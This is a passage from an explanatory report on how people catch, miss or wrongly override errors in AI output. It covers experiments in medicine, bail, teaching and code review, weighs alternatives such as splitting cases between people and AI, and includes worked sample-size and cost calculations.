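| What nearly led to acceptance | The sentence matched the note from the last visit (from memory) |
| Action | Corrected the note and the patient's printed instructions before signing |
| Similar miss | A colleague signed a draft with an outdated dose and had not opened the list |
| Still unknown | Whether this doctor opens the list for every draft |

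A doctor could give the main facts in a minute or two, and a researcher could add the rest later. Someone would have to save the relevant part of the draft and recording promptly, because some hospitals delete recordings within weeks. The record needs only the incorrect passage and enough of the patient's history to explain the error.

Without its last two lines, the record would be only a success story. The colleague's miss suggests that opening the list matters, but one pair isn't enough to prove it. If the doctor opens the list for every draft, that habit may explain the catch. If they opened it only because the missing kidney test had made them suspicious, other doctors would need to learn to notice that kind of gap.

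### Rewards, rankings and privacy

Rewards can encourage people to record catches, but they can also distort the records. If a company paid for each catch, reviewers could report style changes as corrections or count one error as several. They might also reject correct output, hoping nobody would check. The effect of rewards may also fade. In *A qualitative study of the reasons for low patient safety incident reporting*, Indonesian nurses asked for higher pay for reporting, but the paper cites a randomised experiment suggesting that pay rises have only a short-term effect.

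A small reward would be safer if it came after somebody had confirmed that the AI was wrong and the catcher had explained the case to colleagues. The Leeds radiologists received their beer after discussing the case. An organisation could also thank people who report their own misses, which are harder to admit and just as necessary for the comparison.

Managers should not use the records to rank staff, since the number of catches a person reports is a poor measure of skill. Using the records to discipline staff would do more damage, because reviewers who expect punishment for a miss will hide it or tell the interviewer that they checked more than they did. *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*, a review of earlier studies, found that nurses widely fear that reporting an incident will harm their reputation or finances, or lead to legal action. In the Chinese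 hospital, only 36% of nurses agreed that errors received a fair response without punishment.

Anonymous reports reduce this fear but make reconstruction almost impossible. *An analysis of near misses identified by anesthesia providers* describes an online reporting system that didn't record the sender's name or anything that could identify the patient, so the researchers couldn't check what had caused the near misses.

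Confidential reports are a better compromise. ECRI promises confidentiality but knows who sent each report, so it can follow up with the sender. A hospital could do the same by having its safety researchers keep the names and give managers only the lessons. It would also have to tell staff when it might have to disclose their names, such as under a court order.

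## Testing and spreading what good catchers do

Interviews with people who catch AI errors well can suggest habits to copy, but someone has to test whether copying them helps. Four obvious candidates are judging a case before seeing the AI's answer, opening the original record, asking what information the AI could not have had, and checking the claims that matter most. Researchers have tested versions of all four, though they generally took the ideas from theories about how people think rather than from watching good catchers. The results are mixed, and few of the experiments measured both catches and false overrides.

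### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people in Spain to judge three criminal cases from witness statements. A supposed AI system rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high or low, and in the last case its rating contradicted the witnesses. Half the participants gave their verdict before seeing the rating and half gave it after.

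In the last case, 66.2% of those who judged first gave the right verdict, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen the wrong rating. This shows how much harm a wrong rating can do, but not that judging first protects against it, because the first group had not yet seen the rating. Once they saw it and had to confirm or change it, only 43.2% chose the right answer, compared with 34.2% of the other group at the same step. Chance could explain that difference.

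Only 25 of the 150 people accepted the wrong rating, and 58 corrected it. The other 67 must have chosen the remaining option, a medium probability of guilt, so they rejected the AI's error without fixing it.

A second experiment with 260 people and nine cases had a similar result. When people could see the AI's ratings, about 30% of each group correctly judged all three cases that the AI had rated wrongly. Agudo and colleagues cite two earlier experiments, one about food and one about bail, in which people did better if they made their own judgment before seeing the AI's.

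Judging first also helped trainee teachers in China. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, gave them 12 classroom scenarios and asked them to choose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Half of the AI advice each trainee saw was misleading. In one scenario, a pupil rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading version of the advice treated the pupil's silence as a lack of engagement and recommended calling on pupils at random.

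| Trainees' final answers | Judged first | Saw the advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Right plan and reason, after misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the misleading advice in full | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Right plan and reason, after good advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |

Trainees who judged first did about as well with misleading advice as a third group who had no AI, so judging first seems to have protected them. The small difference after good advice was not significant, but the margin of error does not rule out a loss of around ten percentage points.

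The two studies may disagree because of how people gave their final answers. Agudo and colleagues' participants had to confirm or modify the AI's rating, which made it the starting point even for people who had already judged the case. Yan's trainees filled in a new answer, and they had also committed to a reason. Neither study tested this explanation.

Judging first is less useful when the AI is better at the task than the person. In Everett, Bunning and colleagues' *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), 70 American physicians worked on difficult diagnoses. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who judged first 82%, a difference that chance could explain. But the AI-first group scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps. The researchers did not plant wrong advice, so the trial can't show whether judging first would have helped the physicians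 catch it.

In the same trial, physicians who judged the case before using the AI pasted their answers into it along with the case. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently, but the transcripts suggest that the physicians' answers influenced it. Anyone who wants a second opinion from an AI should probably withhold their own answer until the AI has given one.

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* shows how often overruling an accurate AI can lead to errors. Clinicians diagnosed ear images before seeing the AI's opinion, and disagreed with it in 499 of 1,300 assessments. In those cases, their final diagnosis was right 95.9% of the time when they accepted the AI's opinion and 31.7% of the time when they rejected it.

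Hiding the AI's answer altogether can reduce accuracy even more. In one part of their study, Xu and colleagues had people answer smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answer. When the model was right, these people's accuracy was 25.1 points lower than that of people who saw its top two suggestions. When it was wrong, the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly.

Judging first therefore makes most sense for decisions that reviewers can often get right by themselves. For drafts, a quicker version would be for reviewers to write down two or three required facts before they start reading. That could also help them notice omissions, but none of these experiments tested this.

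### Opening the source

How safe it is to rely on checking an answer against its source depends on who chose the source. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested an AI that answers questions about skin disease and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions, then saw the AI's answers, judged whether its sources supported them, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

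| Situation | At least one source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to support the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: switched to the AI's answer | 76.9% | 34.0% |
| Physician right, AI wrong: kept own answer | 34.8% | 92.0% |

Physicians nearly always resisted a wrong answer when none of the sources seemed to support it, but they gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases when a source did seem to support the wrong one.

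These figures don't prove that the sources changed the physicians' minds. Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign how well supported each answer would seem, and a physician who already doubted an answer may have judged its sources more harshly. Every physician saw sources, so the study also can't show whether people do better with sources than without. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes an earlier study in which sources made people less likely to accept wrong suggestions, while explanations made them trust right and wrong suggestions alike.

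A source that an AI selects may reflect the same mistake as its answer. For example, the AI may cite a real guideline for the wrong disease. The hotline workers in Allegheny County, however, could open the original records and find facts that the faulty score had left out. A reviewer should therefore open the full record the AI worked from, not just the passages it cites, and look for anything that contradicts the answer. No experiment described here has randomly assigned reviewers to work with or without the full record.

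### Asking what the AI could not know

The stronger bail judges seem to have made good use of facts that were left out of the algorithm. Reviewers could imitate them by asking what information they have about a case that the AI lacks. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports the closest test of this idea. People reviewed an AI's plan for a piece of writing and the draft that followed. They saw prompts about the plan's assumptions, "what if" prompts, both or neither.

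People who saw only the prompts about assumptions were best at judging whether the work contained errors. They also made the fewest unnecessary corrections relative to their opportunities to do so, although none of the differences in that rate was statistically significant. People who saw both kinds of prompt did worse than this group, and people who saw only "what if" prompts did worst. The result gives some reason to try asking reviewers a single question about assumptions, but no reason to give them a long list of questions.

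An AI may also lack facts that it made no assumptions about. A nurse who has just spoken to a patient may know that the patient stopped taking a drug yesterday, but may need a prompt to recall it while reading the AI's draft. The bail study suggests, though, that some people will respond to such a prompt with a fact that doesn't matter, like the weaker judges who reacted strongly to an address in another state. People should probably also be asked whether the fact would change the AI's answer.

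### Checking the claims that matter most

Few reviewers have time to check everything. The workshops in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* gave people 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak or to focus on borderline grades, though the workshops didn't measure whether this helped them catch more errors.

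A reviewer who has to choose what to check should consider how much harm an error would do as well as how likely it is. Suppose checking an item takes half a minute and the reviewer's time costs $1 a minute, so each check costs 50 cents. If 2% of the drug doses in AI drafts are wrong and a wrong dose costs $500 on average, a check that reliably finds the error saves about $10 per dose. If 5% of dates are wrong but a wrong date costs only $5, checking a date saves 25 cents and isn't worth the time, even though wrong dates are more common.

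Software can also point reviewers to suspicious claims. The consulting firm Accenture and researchers at MIT tested this with business researchers who had to write two company summaries from ChatGPT's text. Chakraborty (2024) reports 140 participants in *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors*. One group saw likely errors highlighted in orange and omissions listed in blue. A second group also saw text that was probably correct in purple. A control group saw no highlighting.

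*Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that the control group missed 31% more errors than the other groups on the first summary and 10% more on the second. The difference was larger for omissions. The control group found 17% of them, compared with 54% for people who saw only likely errors and omissions marked and 48% for people who also saw correct text marked. Marking correct text as well added 43% to the time taken for the first summary and 61% for the second, while marking only errors and omissions made no significant difference to the time.

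This is good evidence that people catch more errors when something shows them where to look. It is weaker evidence for a real product, because the researchers produced the highlighting partly by hand. They also planted some errors without highlighting them, which could have shown whether people stop looking for problems in unmarked text. The article doesn't report the catch rate for those errors or the false override rate.

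*Beyond the Chat* (2023) tested a text editor that helped people verify an AI's suggestions as they wrote and audit the document afterwards. Doing both prevented or detected 73% of the inaccurate edits, more than three times as many as doing neither. This suggests that reviewers benefit from a separate check when they are no longer busy writing.

Highlighting doesn't always help. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people judged tutoring decisions with advice from an AI. Highlighting text did not significantly change how often they went wrong when the AI was right, but written reasons from the AI did reduce these mistakes. With highlighting, professional tutors made more of these mistakes than members of the public, so experts may need as much help to avoid wrongly overriding the AI as to catch its errors.

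### Training people to detect AI errors

Practising with a faulty machine is an older idea than today's AI. In a study published in 2008 by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 24 people ran a simulated process plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced rare failures of the aid during training later checked its advice more thoroughly. They still didn't check it completely, and the researchers concluded that such training might not be enough to prevent complacency.

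Practice lets people experience an error, while many AI courses only describe the risk. Puppart and Aru (2025) tested one such description in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. They randomly chose some high school students to read a text about how ChatGPT works and where it fails. All the students then solved mathematics puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong.

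Students adopted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions. Those who had read the text did not catch significantly more of them than the others did, but they ignored more of the right suggestions. A study that counted only catches would have missed that the lesson raised the false override rate.

Longer courses don't fully protect people from AI errors either. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI literacy training worked through six fictional cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. The researchers inserted serious errors into the suggestions for some of the physicians, and this group scored significantly lower than those with error-free suggestions. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026) reports a difference of 14 percentage points, but describes the comparison group as having no AI help.

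Everyone in that trial had taken the course, so untrained physicians might have done even worse. KAUST describes a separate trial in which an AI literacy course raised physicians' diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 points. A course can therefore make people much better at using AI, but they can still be misled by its errors.

Other results are more encouraging. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* covers three experiments in which people classified invented tissue samples with help from a biased AI, and reports that warnings made them less likely to adopt its bias. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that AI literacy training improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. Managing a tool well is a different skill from catching its errors, though it may help people to catch them.

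A sensible course would have people review realistic outputs, some right and some wrong, then show them what they missed and what they wrongly changed. Reviewers seldom get this feedback at work.

### Passing on top performers' habits

In an experiment published in 2020, Sandvik and colleagues tested a way for workers at a sales firm to share what they know. Some workers held structured meetings with a randomly chosen colleague and asked for advice. Their sales rose by more than 20% on average, and the gain lasted at least 20 weeks after the experiment ended. Bonuses tied to a pair's joint sales also raised sales, but only temporarily.

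People who review AI output may also share useful knowledge if somebody gives them a reason and a time to ask each other. A hospital could pair reviewers for half an hour a week to discuss a draft that one of them had corrected. But a reviewer might adopt a colleague's bad habit and never find out that it was bad, whereas salespeople can soon tell from their sales whether a new tactic works.

Work records can also reveal good advice that no worker has put into words. Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri had people manage a virtual kitchen in an online game and used a computer program to extract short tips from records of earlier play. The tips improved players' performance, and players combined them with what they had learned on their own. The program looked for the changes that would bring players closest to the best strategy it could calculate, so the tips didn't have to match what the top players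 did.

A similar program could search the logs of people who review AI output for actions that precede catches, such as opening the prescription list before reading the plan. But it might recommend an action that reviewers take only after they become suspicious.

How an employer introduces a habit matters too. The newsletter The Commonplace (2026) summarises a retail field experiment by Farach and colleagues. Rigid rules for working with AI reduced the quantity and quality of people's work, while brief training in how to think about working with AI modestly improved the best work. Letting staff choose their own role models and ideas, as they did at Parkland, may work better than a compulsory checklist.

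### Advantages that nobody can copy

Some good catchers succeed because of their experience or working conditions. Telling others to copy them won't help unless the employer changes the job.

Skill takes years to acquire. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When the suggestions were correct, all groups rated around 80% of the mammograms correctly. When the suggestions were wrong, inexperienced readers rated only 19.8% correctly, and very experienced readers 45.5%. An employer could give the hardest cases to the most experienced people, but even they were usually misled when the AI was wrong.

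Time is easier to provide. If a good catcher spends three minutes on each draft and colleagues' targets allow only one minute, the employer has to change the targets. Access may mean letting a pharmacist open the recording of a visit, or keeping the recording long enough for someone to use it. Authority means that a junior employee can stop a wrong output without finding a manager. Peh and colleagues point out that reviewers also have to know which decisions are theirs to make, even when an AI confidently offers to make them.

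Rewarding accuracy can also change behaviour. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with access to mostly wrong AI advice almost stopped admitting that they didn't know an answer. When paid for accuracy, they asked for less advice, admitted ignorance somewhat more often and gave more accurate answers, but they still admitted ignorance far less often than people without AI. An employer that rewards only speed may be discouraging the doubts that lead people to catch errors.

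In Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, Renée Gosline, who worked on the Accenture experiment, warns against "individual-level solutions for structural problems". People in that experiment caught more errors with highlighting but were no more likely than the control group to say they knew which errors to look for. The benefit may have come from the highlighting and ended when it was removed.

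An employer can test whether a good catcher succeeds because of a better method or because of better working conditions. It could give a few average reviewers the same time, access and authority as the good catcher for a month and test everyone on the same planted errors. If the average reviewers then do as well as the good catcher, there may be no special method to teach.

### A trial to compare catches with misses

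None of these experiments shows whether people learn more from catches or from misses. To find out, researchers could randomly assign reviewers to three groups. All three groups would study the same wrong AI outputs for the same length of time and see the correct versions. They would also read two accounts of each output by people who had reviewed it, and only these accounts would differ between groups.

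| Group | Accounts that the reviewers read |
|---|---|
| Misses only | Two people who missed the error |
| Catches only | Two people who caught it |
| Matched pairs | One person who caught it and one who missed it |

The test would include a group that studies only successes, which the Israeli army refused to allow. All the reviewers would also study some correct outputs so that they didn't learn to suspect everything.

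The researchers would then test everyone on new outputs with planted errors, including some kinds not covered in the training. They would repeat the test a few months later with different outputs, because early gains may not last. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people judged false information much more accurately while an AI was helping them, but their accuracy without it fell over the next four weeks.

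Suppose reviewers in one group catch 40% of errors and the researchers want to detect a rise to 50% in another. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of decisions needed in each group is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.1² ≈ 385

The formula applies only if every decision is independent. Some reviewers are better than others, so researchers learn less from 20 decisions by one person than from 20 decisions by different people. If each reviewer sees 20 errors and the correlation between one person's decisions is 0.1, the researchers have to multiply the number of decisions the formula gives by 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. They then need about 1,117 decisions per group, which takes 56 reviewers per group and 168 altogether.

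Showing each reviewer more errors would only slightly reduce the number of reviewers the trial needs. Even with 40 errors each, it would need 48 reviewers per group. Testing everyone before the training would help more, because the researchers could then adjust for how good each reviewer already was at catching errors.

Fifty-six reviewers per group is close to the minimum. Comparing all three groups with one another takes three tests, any of which could produce a false result by chance, and a standard correction for this raises the number to 75. A rise of ten points may also be too much to expect when every group receives some training. To detect a rise from 40% to 45%, the trial would need about 222 reviewers per group even without the correction. Several hospitals that use the same AI tool would probably have to take part.

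The trial also has to be large enough to detect harm. Suppose each reviewer sees 80 correct outputs along with the 20 wrong ones. A ten-point rise in the catch rate would mean two more catches per reviewer, but a rise in the false override rate from 10% to 15% would mean four more correct outputs changed per reviewer. Detecting that rise would take about 76 reviewers per group if the same correlation applied. With only 56 per group, the researchers could easily miss it and recommend training that did more harm than good.

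Screen logs could show whether reviewers had adopted the habits they read about. If the matched-pairs group opened the original record more often but caught no more errors, the researchers would know that the training had changed people's behaviour but taught the wrong habit.

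## When to rely on something other than human catching

Helping people catch more AI errors is only one way to make AI safer at work. An organisation could instead fix the AI, keep it away from cases it handles badly, or combine its judgment with a person's in a way that doesn't depend on anyone spotting a mistake. Some of these do better than ordinary review, although they can let more of the AI's errors through.

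### The case against relying on vigilance

People are bad at watching for rare faults in something that usually works. In the JAMA commentary *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) argue that human watchfulness is too unreliable to depend on for the safety of medical AI. In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*, Ratwani draws the same lesson from the simulation in which most physicians missed errors in AI-drafted messages, and says people "generally are not very good at these vigilance-type tasks".

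Even a person who notices an error may not act on it. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who examines a lump in a patient's thyroid and judges it a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the AI's assessment could lead to unnecessary and harmful care. Overriding it means writing a justification and reassuring the patient, and if the AI turns out to be right, the doctor may be liable for a delayed cancer diagnosis. Training this doctor to notice errors wouldn't help, because the doctor already disagrees with the AI.

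American and European regulators and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians approve AI output before anyone uses it. Toro-Tobon objects that this shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors who have little time or attention to spare. A legal and policy expert interviewed for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* compared this arrangement to a football team that sends everyone off the field except the goalkeeper.

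A critic could add that the person best at catching AI errors protects only the people whose cases they see, whereas fixing the AI protects everyone. It is also hard to tell who is best at catching errors, and most of the bail judges would have done better to follow the algorithm. On this view, money spent studying people who catch errors well would do more good if it went into better systems.

Vigilance is a weak safeguard, as critics say, but low catch rates don't show that people can't do better. Effective oversight requires time and authority, according to a commentary described in Duke Health's *Comment*, and many reviewers lack one or both. Adler-Milstein and colleagues also suggest ways to design AI tools that make human vigilance more effective.

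### Giving each case to a person or to the AI

One alternative to human review is to let the AI decide some cases alone and leave the rest to people. The strongest evidence for this comes from a radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, in which 227 radiologists judged chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. Measured against the combined opinion of five specialists, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Radiologists who saw its predictions moved their estimates towards them but became no more accurate on average.

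The AI's predictions helped when they ruled out a condition with high confidence and did harm when they were uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes by radiologists, who gave the AI's evidence too little weight and treated it as separate from their own even though both came from the same X-ray.

Suppose a condition affects 20% of patients, and a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of it at 60%. The AI, relying on the same shadow, also says 60%. This adds no new information, so the radiologist should stay at 60%. Someone who mistook the AI's prediction for separate evidence and gave it full weight would go up to 90%. The weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated for their radiologists imply a rise to about 70%.

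The researchers then worked out who should handle each case, given the AI's prediction, the harm of a wrong decision and a $10 cost for involving a radiologist. If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost everything. As that cost rises, radiologists should see more cases, up to 51%, and judge most of them without seeing the AI's prediction. Compared with having radiologists read every X-ray unaided, the most accurate division of cases reduced the harm from wrong decisions and saved $4.90 per patient in radiologists' time.

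Under this arrangement, people catch few AI errors because they rarely see the AI's answers. When the AI is confident and wrong, no one corrects the error. The arrangement is better on average only because people would make more mistakes than the AI on the cases where it is confident.

However, the AI in this experiment dates from 2019 and used only the X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues caution that the result may not hold for generative AI, such as the tools that draft notes. They also calculate that many more cases should go to radiologists with AI help if radiologists could learn to combine the AI's predictions with their own judgment correctly. About 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI. Later work that the researchers cite found that experience and unaided accuracy were poor predictors of who gains most, but that people who judged their own accuracy well gained more. The ability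 to judge one's own accuracy may therefore be a better quality to look for in an overseer than seniority.

The other experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, on fact-checking, leads to a similar design. If an AI gives a statement a 95% chance of being true, and its probabilities match how often it is right, then accepting its verdict automatically will be correct 95% of the time. If people who see the same prediction are correct only 85% of the time, they should be left out of the decision. When the AI gives a 55% chance, people can do better than the AI by being right just over 55% of the time. The best policy in the experiment was to automate the confident cases and give people the uncertain ones. Showing them the AI's predictions for those cases added almost nothing.

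The original fact-checker was GPT-4o. The researchers estimated that with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, the best policy would send far fewer statements to people and be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. But the participants were members of the public checking facts online, who had less to contribute than, say, a nurse who has just spoken to the patient.

The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarises a plan by Price, who wants hospitals to give clinicians clear and limited oversight roles for now. In the longer term, Price wants regulators to test whether medical AI can work safely without constant supervision.

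### Keeping the two judgments apart

Berger and colleagues tested another alternative, in which a person and an AI judge a case separately and a second person settles any disagreement. This was more accurate in all ten datasets than the usual practice of showing people the AI's advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

When the AI was wrong, however, separate judgments were 11.89 points less accurate than ordinary advice, because people who see advice mostly stick to their own first answer, right or wrong, whereas a second person has no earlier answer to defend. The table applies the averages from Berger and colleagues to 1,000 cases, about 340 of which involve a disagreement.

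| Disagreement | Right answers with ordinary advice | Right answers with separate judgments |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, first person wrong (210 cases) | 71 | 149 |
| AI wrong, first person right (130 cases) | 104 | 61 |
| Total (340 cases) | 175 | 210 |

Separate judgments lose 43 catches but avoid 78 false overrides. This gives a net gain of 3.5 points, slightly less than the researchers' direct estimate. An organisation that counted only catches would choose the less accurate method.

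Ordinary advice might still be the right choice if AI errors were especially harmful. By the figures in the table, it is better once a missed AI error does about 1.8 times as much harm as a false override. The threshold is closer to three times under the researchers' separate estimates for right and wrong AI answers.

Using a second person also costs money, and the method needed one in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. But an organisation could save its best people for this role, where their talent still matters even if they never see the AI's answer. Separate judgments beat ordinary advice by 5.6 to 17 points when the second person was among the top third of performers, but did slightly worse than ordinary advice when that person came from the bottom third.

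Berger and colleagues used past answers, so they can't show whether people would try less hard if they knew someone else would settle disagreements. Their method also suits choices between two options. Two people writing up the same patient's visit won't write identical notes, so a hospital would have to apply the method to specific facts, such as whether a dose had changed.

### Whether two imperfect checkers are better than one

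A person and an AI who check the same work may often miss the same thing. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, gives the example of a laboratory where a researcher spots 80% of hazards and an AI spots 70%. The researcher misses 20% and the AI 30%, so Radpour calculates that both miss only 6% (0.2 × 0.3), which is correct only if their misses are independent.

That multiplication is correct only if the AI is no more likely to miss a hazard when the researcher has missed it too. In general:

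share missed by both = share the person misses × share of those that the AI also misses

| Share of the person's misses that the AI also misses | Hazards missed by both |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 30% (independent misses) | 6% |
| 60% | 12% |
| 100% | 20% |

With the same two checkers, anywhere from none to a fifth of the hazards could get through. Radpour acknowledges that the gain depends on uncorrelated errors, and expects them to be largely uncorrelated when AI advises, because software doesn't get tired or distracted. That is reasonable for lapses of attention, but some hazards are hard for any checker to see.

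In the averages from Berger and colleagues, people were wrong in roughly 31% of cases and the AI in 23%. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong in about 7% of cases, but both were wrong in about 10%. The overlap grows if the person sees the AI's answer and defers to it, which Radpour calls the most dangerous situation.

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that a health system should check whether its clinicians and its AI fail on the same cases before relying on either to catch the other's errors. A hospital could do this by giving both the same cases with known errors.

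Humans and AI systems may be good at catching different kinds of errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that AI systems asked to check clinical notes were especially bad at noticing omissions, and none of five kinds of remedy fixed this. Physicians in the patient-message simulation caught omissions about as often as factual errors, though only a quarter to a third of either. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different tasks, but it suggests that a hospital that replaced its human reviewers with a second AI could miss many of the omissions that people now catch.

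Radpour's example also has the AI checking the person. Participants interviewed for *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* worried about tools that would need constant watching, and preferred AI that checked their readings of scans in the background.

Adding a checker increases false alarms as well as catches. If a person wrongly flags 10% of safe items and an AI wrongly flags 20%, between them they will wrongly flag 28%, provided their mistakes are independent. Radpour regards false alarms as a minor nuisance compared with missed hazards. That may be true in a laboratory, but in the thyroid example a false alarm could lead to an unnecessary biopsy.

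### What changes as AI improves

A better AI makes fewer errors, but AHRQ warns that complacent reviewers may catch a smaller share of them. Patients can still be safer overall. If an AI's error rate falls from 10% to 1% and reviewers' catch rate falls from 50% to 20%, the share of outputs with an uncaught error drops from 5% to 0.8%. But reviewers must then read 500 outputs for every error they catch, which costs $500 if each output takes a minute to review and each minute costs $1.

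Review can do more harm than good when the AI makes few errors. Reviewer A in the earlier example caught half of all errors and wrongly changed 3.3% of right outputs, which left fewer errors than no review. If only ten of the 1,000 outputs had been wrong, the same reviewer would have caught five errors and introduced about 33, assuming each false override creates an error. A sensible reviewer would override less readily as the AI improved, but would then catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

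In some tests, people already make the AI's results worse. According to *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), AI working alone can do better on complex medical reasoning than doctors who have access to the same AI. The article adds that such studies cover only part of what doctors do and that many of the participants had never used advanced AI.

Reviewers may also lose the knowledge that helps them catch errors. AHRQ gives the example of a radiologist who relies on AI and gradually becomes worse at reading scans without it. It also notes that people remember information better if they produced it themselves, so doctors who let an AI write their notes may remember less about their patients. A doctor who has forgotten what the patient said can't check the draft from memory.

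AI output can also grow faster than the time people have to review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that had set out to double its output with AI. Compared with earlier levels, the number of proposed code changes rose to 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them rose to 1.5 times.

| | Before | After |
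|---|---|---|
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an automated tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Because there were so many more changes, the number that reviewers commented on still rose by about two thirds, but the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, and approved about twice as many without comment as before.

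The company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes. Human review may have been catching little that the automated tools missed, or the company may not have found the extra faults yet. The researchers see the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that their measures would miss many defects and long-term maintenance problems.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar trend in public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI use. For contributors who ran fleets of AI agents, the figure fell below 30%. It was already lower for these contributors in early 2024, at about 50%, before such agents existed, so AI explains only part of the gap.

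### Using catches to repair the system

Better human catching can lead to better systems, because engineers have to find out what is wrong with a system before they can repair it. Suppose an AI scribe confuses patients with their spouses in one of every 200 drafts, and a hospital produces 10,000 drafts a month. Reviewers who catch 40% of the 50 resulting errors would stop 20. Training them to catch 50% would stop five more. If the hospital reported the 20 caught errors to the supplier, and the supplier then eliminated nine tenths of such errors, there would be 45 fewer each month.

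In this example, the repair does far more good than the training, as the critics say it should, but the supplier learns about the fault from people who caught it.

Software can detect some faults without human help. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* suggests that physicians may find malfunctions hard to detect, and asking them to judge first did not improve their oversight. The researchers think hospitals and developers are better placed to detect faults, using monitoring tools that cover many cases. At the child abuse hotline, for example, where each worker saw only one family at a time, an automatic check might have detected that the risk tool had begun to return zeros for families with long histories.

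Monitoring software works best when someone knows what to look for, and catches can show them. Catches can also show which information the AI lacks. Patient histories, which the AI lacked, made the radiologists' estimates 4% more accurate. If most catches in a hospital depend on something the patient said after the recording stopped, the hospital could record longer or ask doctors to add that information before the AI starts writing.

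Records of catches, misses and false overrides would also help an organisation decide which cases people should see, by showing where people do better than the AI. An AI's overall accuracy doesn't show this. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To make the results equally reliable, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's work but 29.6% of the second's. The second system was presumably better at signalling which of its answers were doubtful.

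A hospital that repaired its AI using only the errors people caught would leave in place the faults that nobody noticed. Once the AI handles high-confidence cases without human review, nobody will catch its errors in those cases. The hospital would have to keep checking a random sample of them to know when the AI had started to fail.

Such checks need skilled people. If the AI decides 10,000 cases alone and gets 1% wrong, a random sample of 500 will contain about five errors. A reviewer who catches 40% of errors would find two of them, and one who catches 80% would find four. A hospital with only a few excellent catchers might therefore do better to have them review such a sample, with plenty of time and access to the full records, than to have them hurry through every draft.
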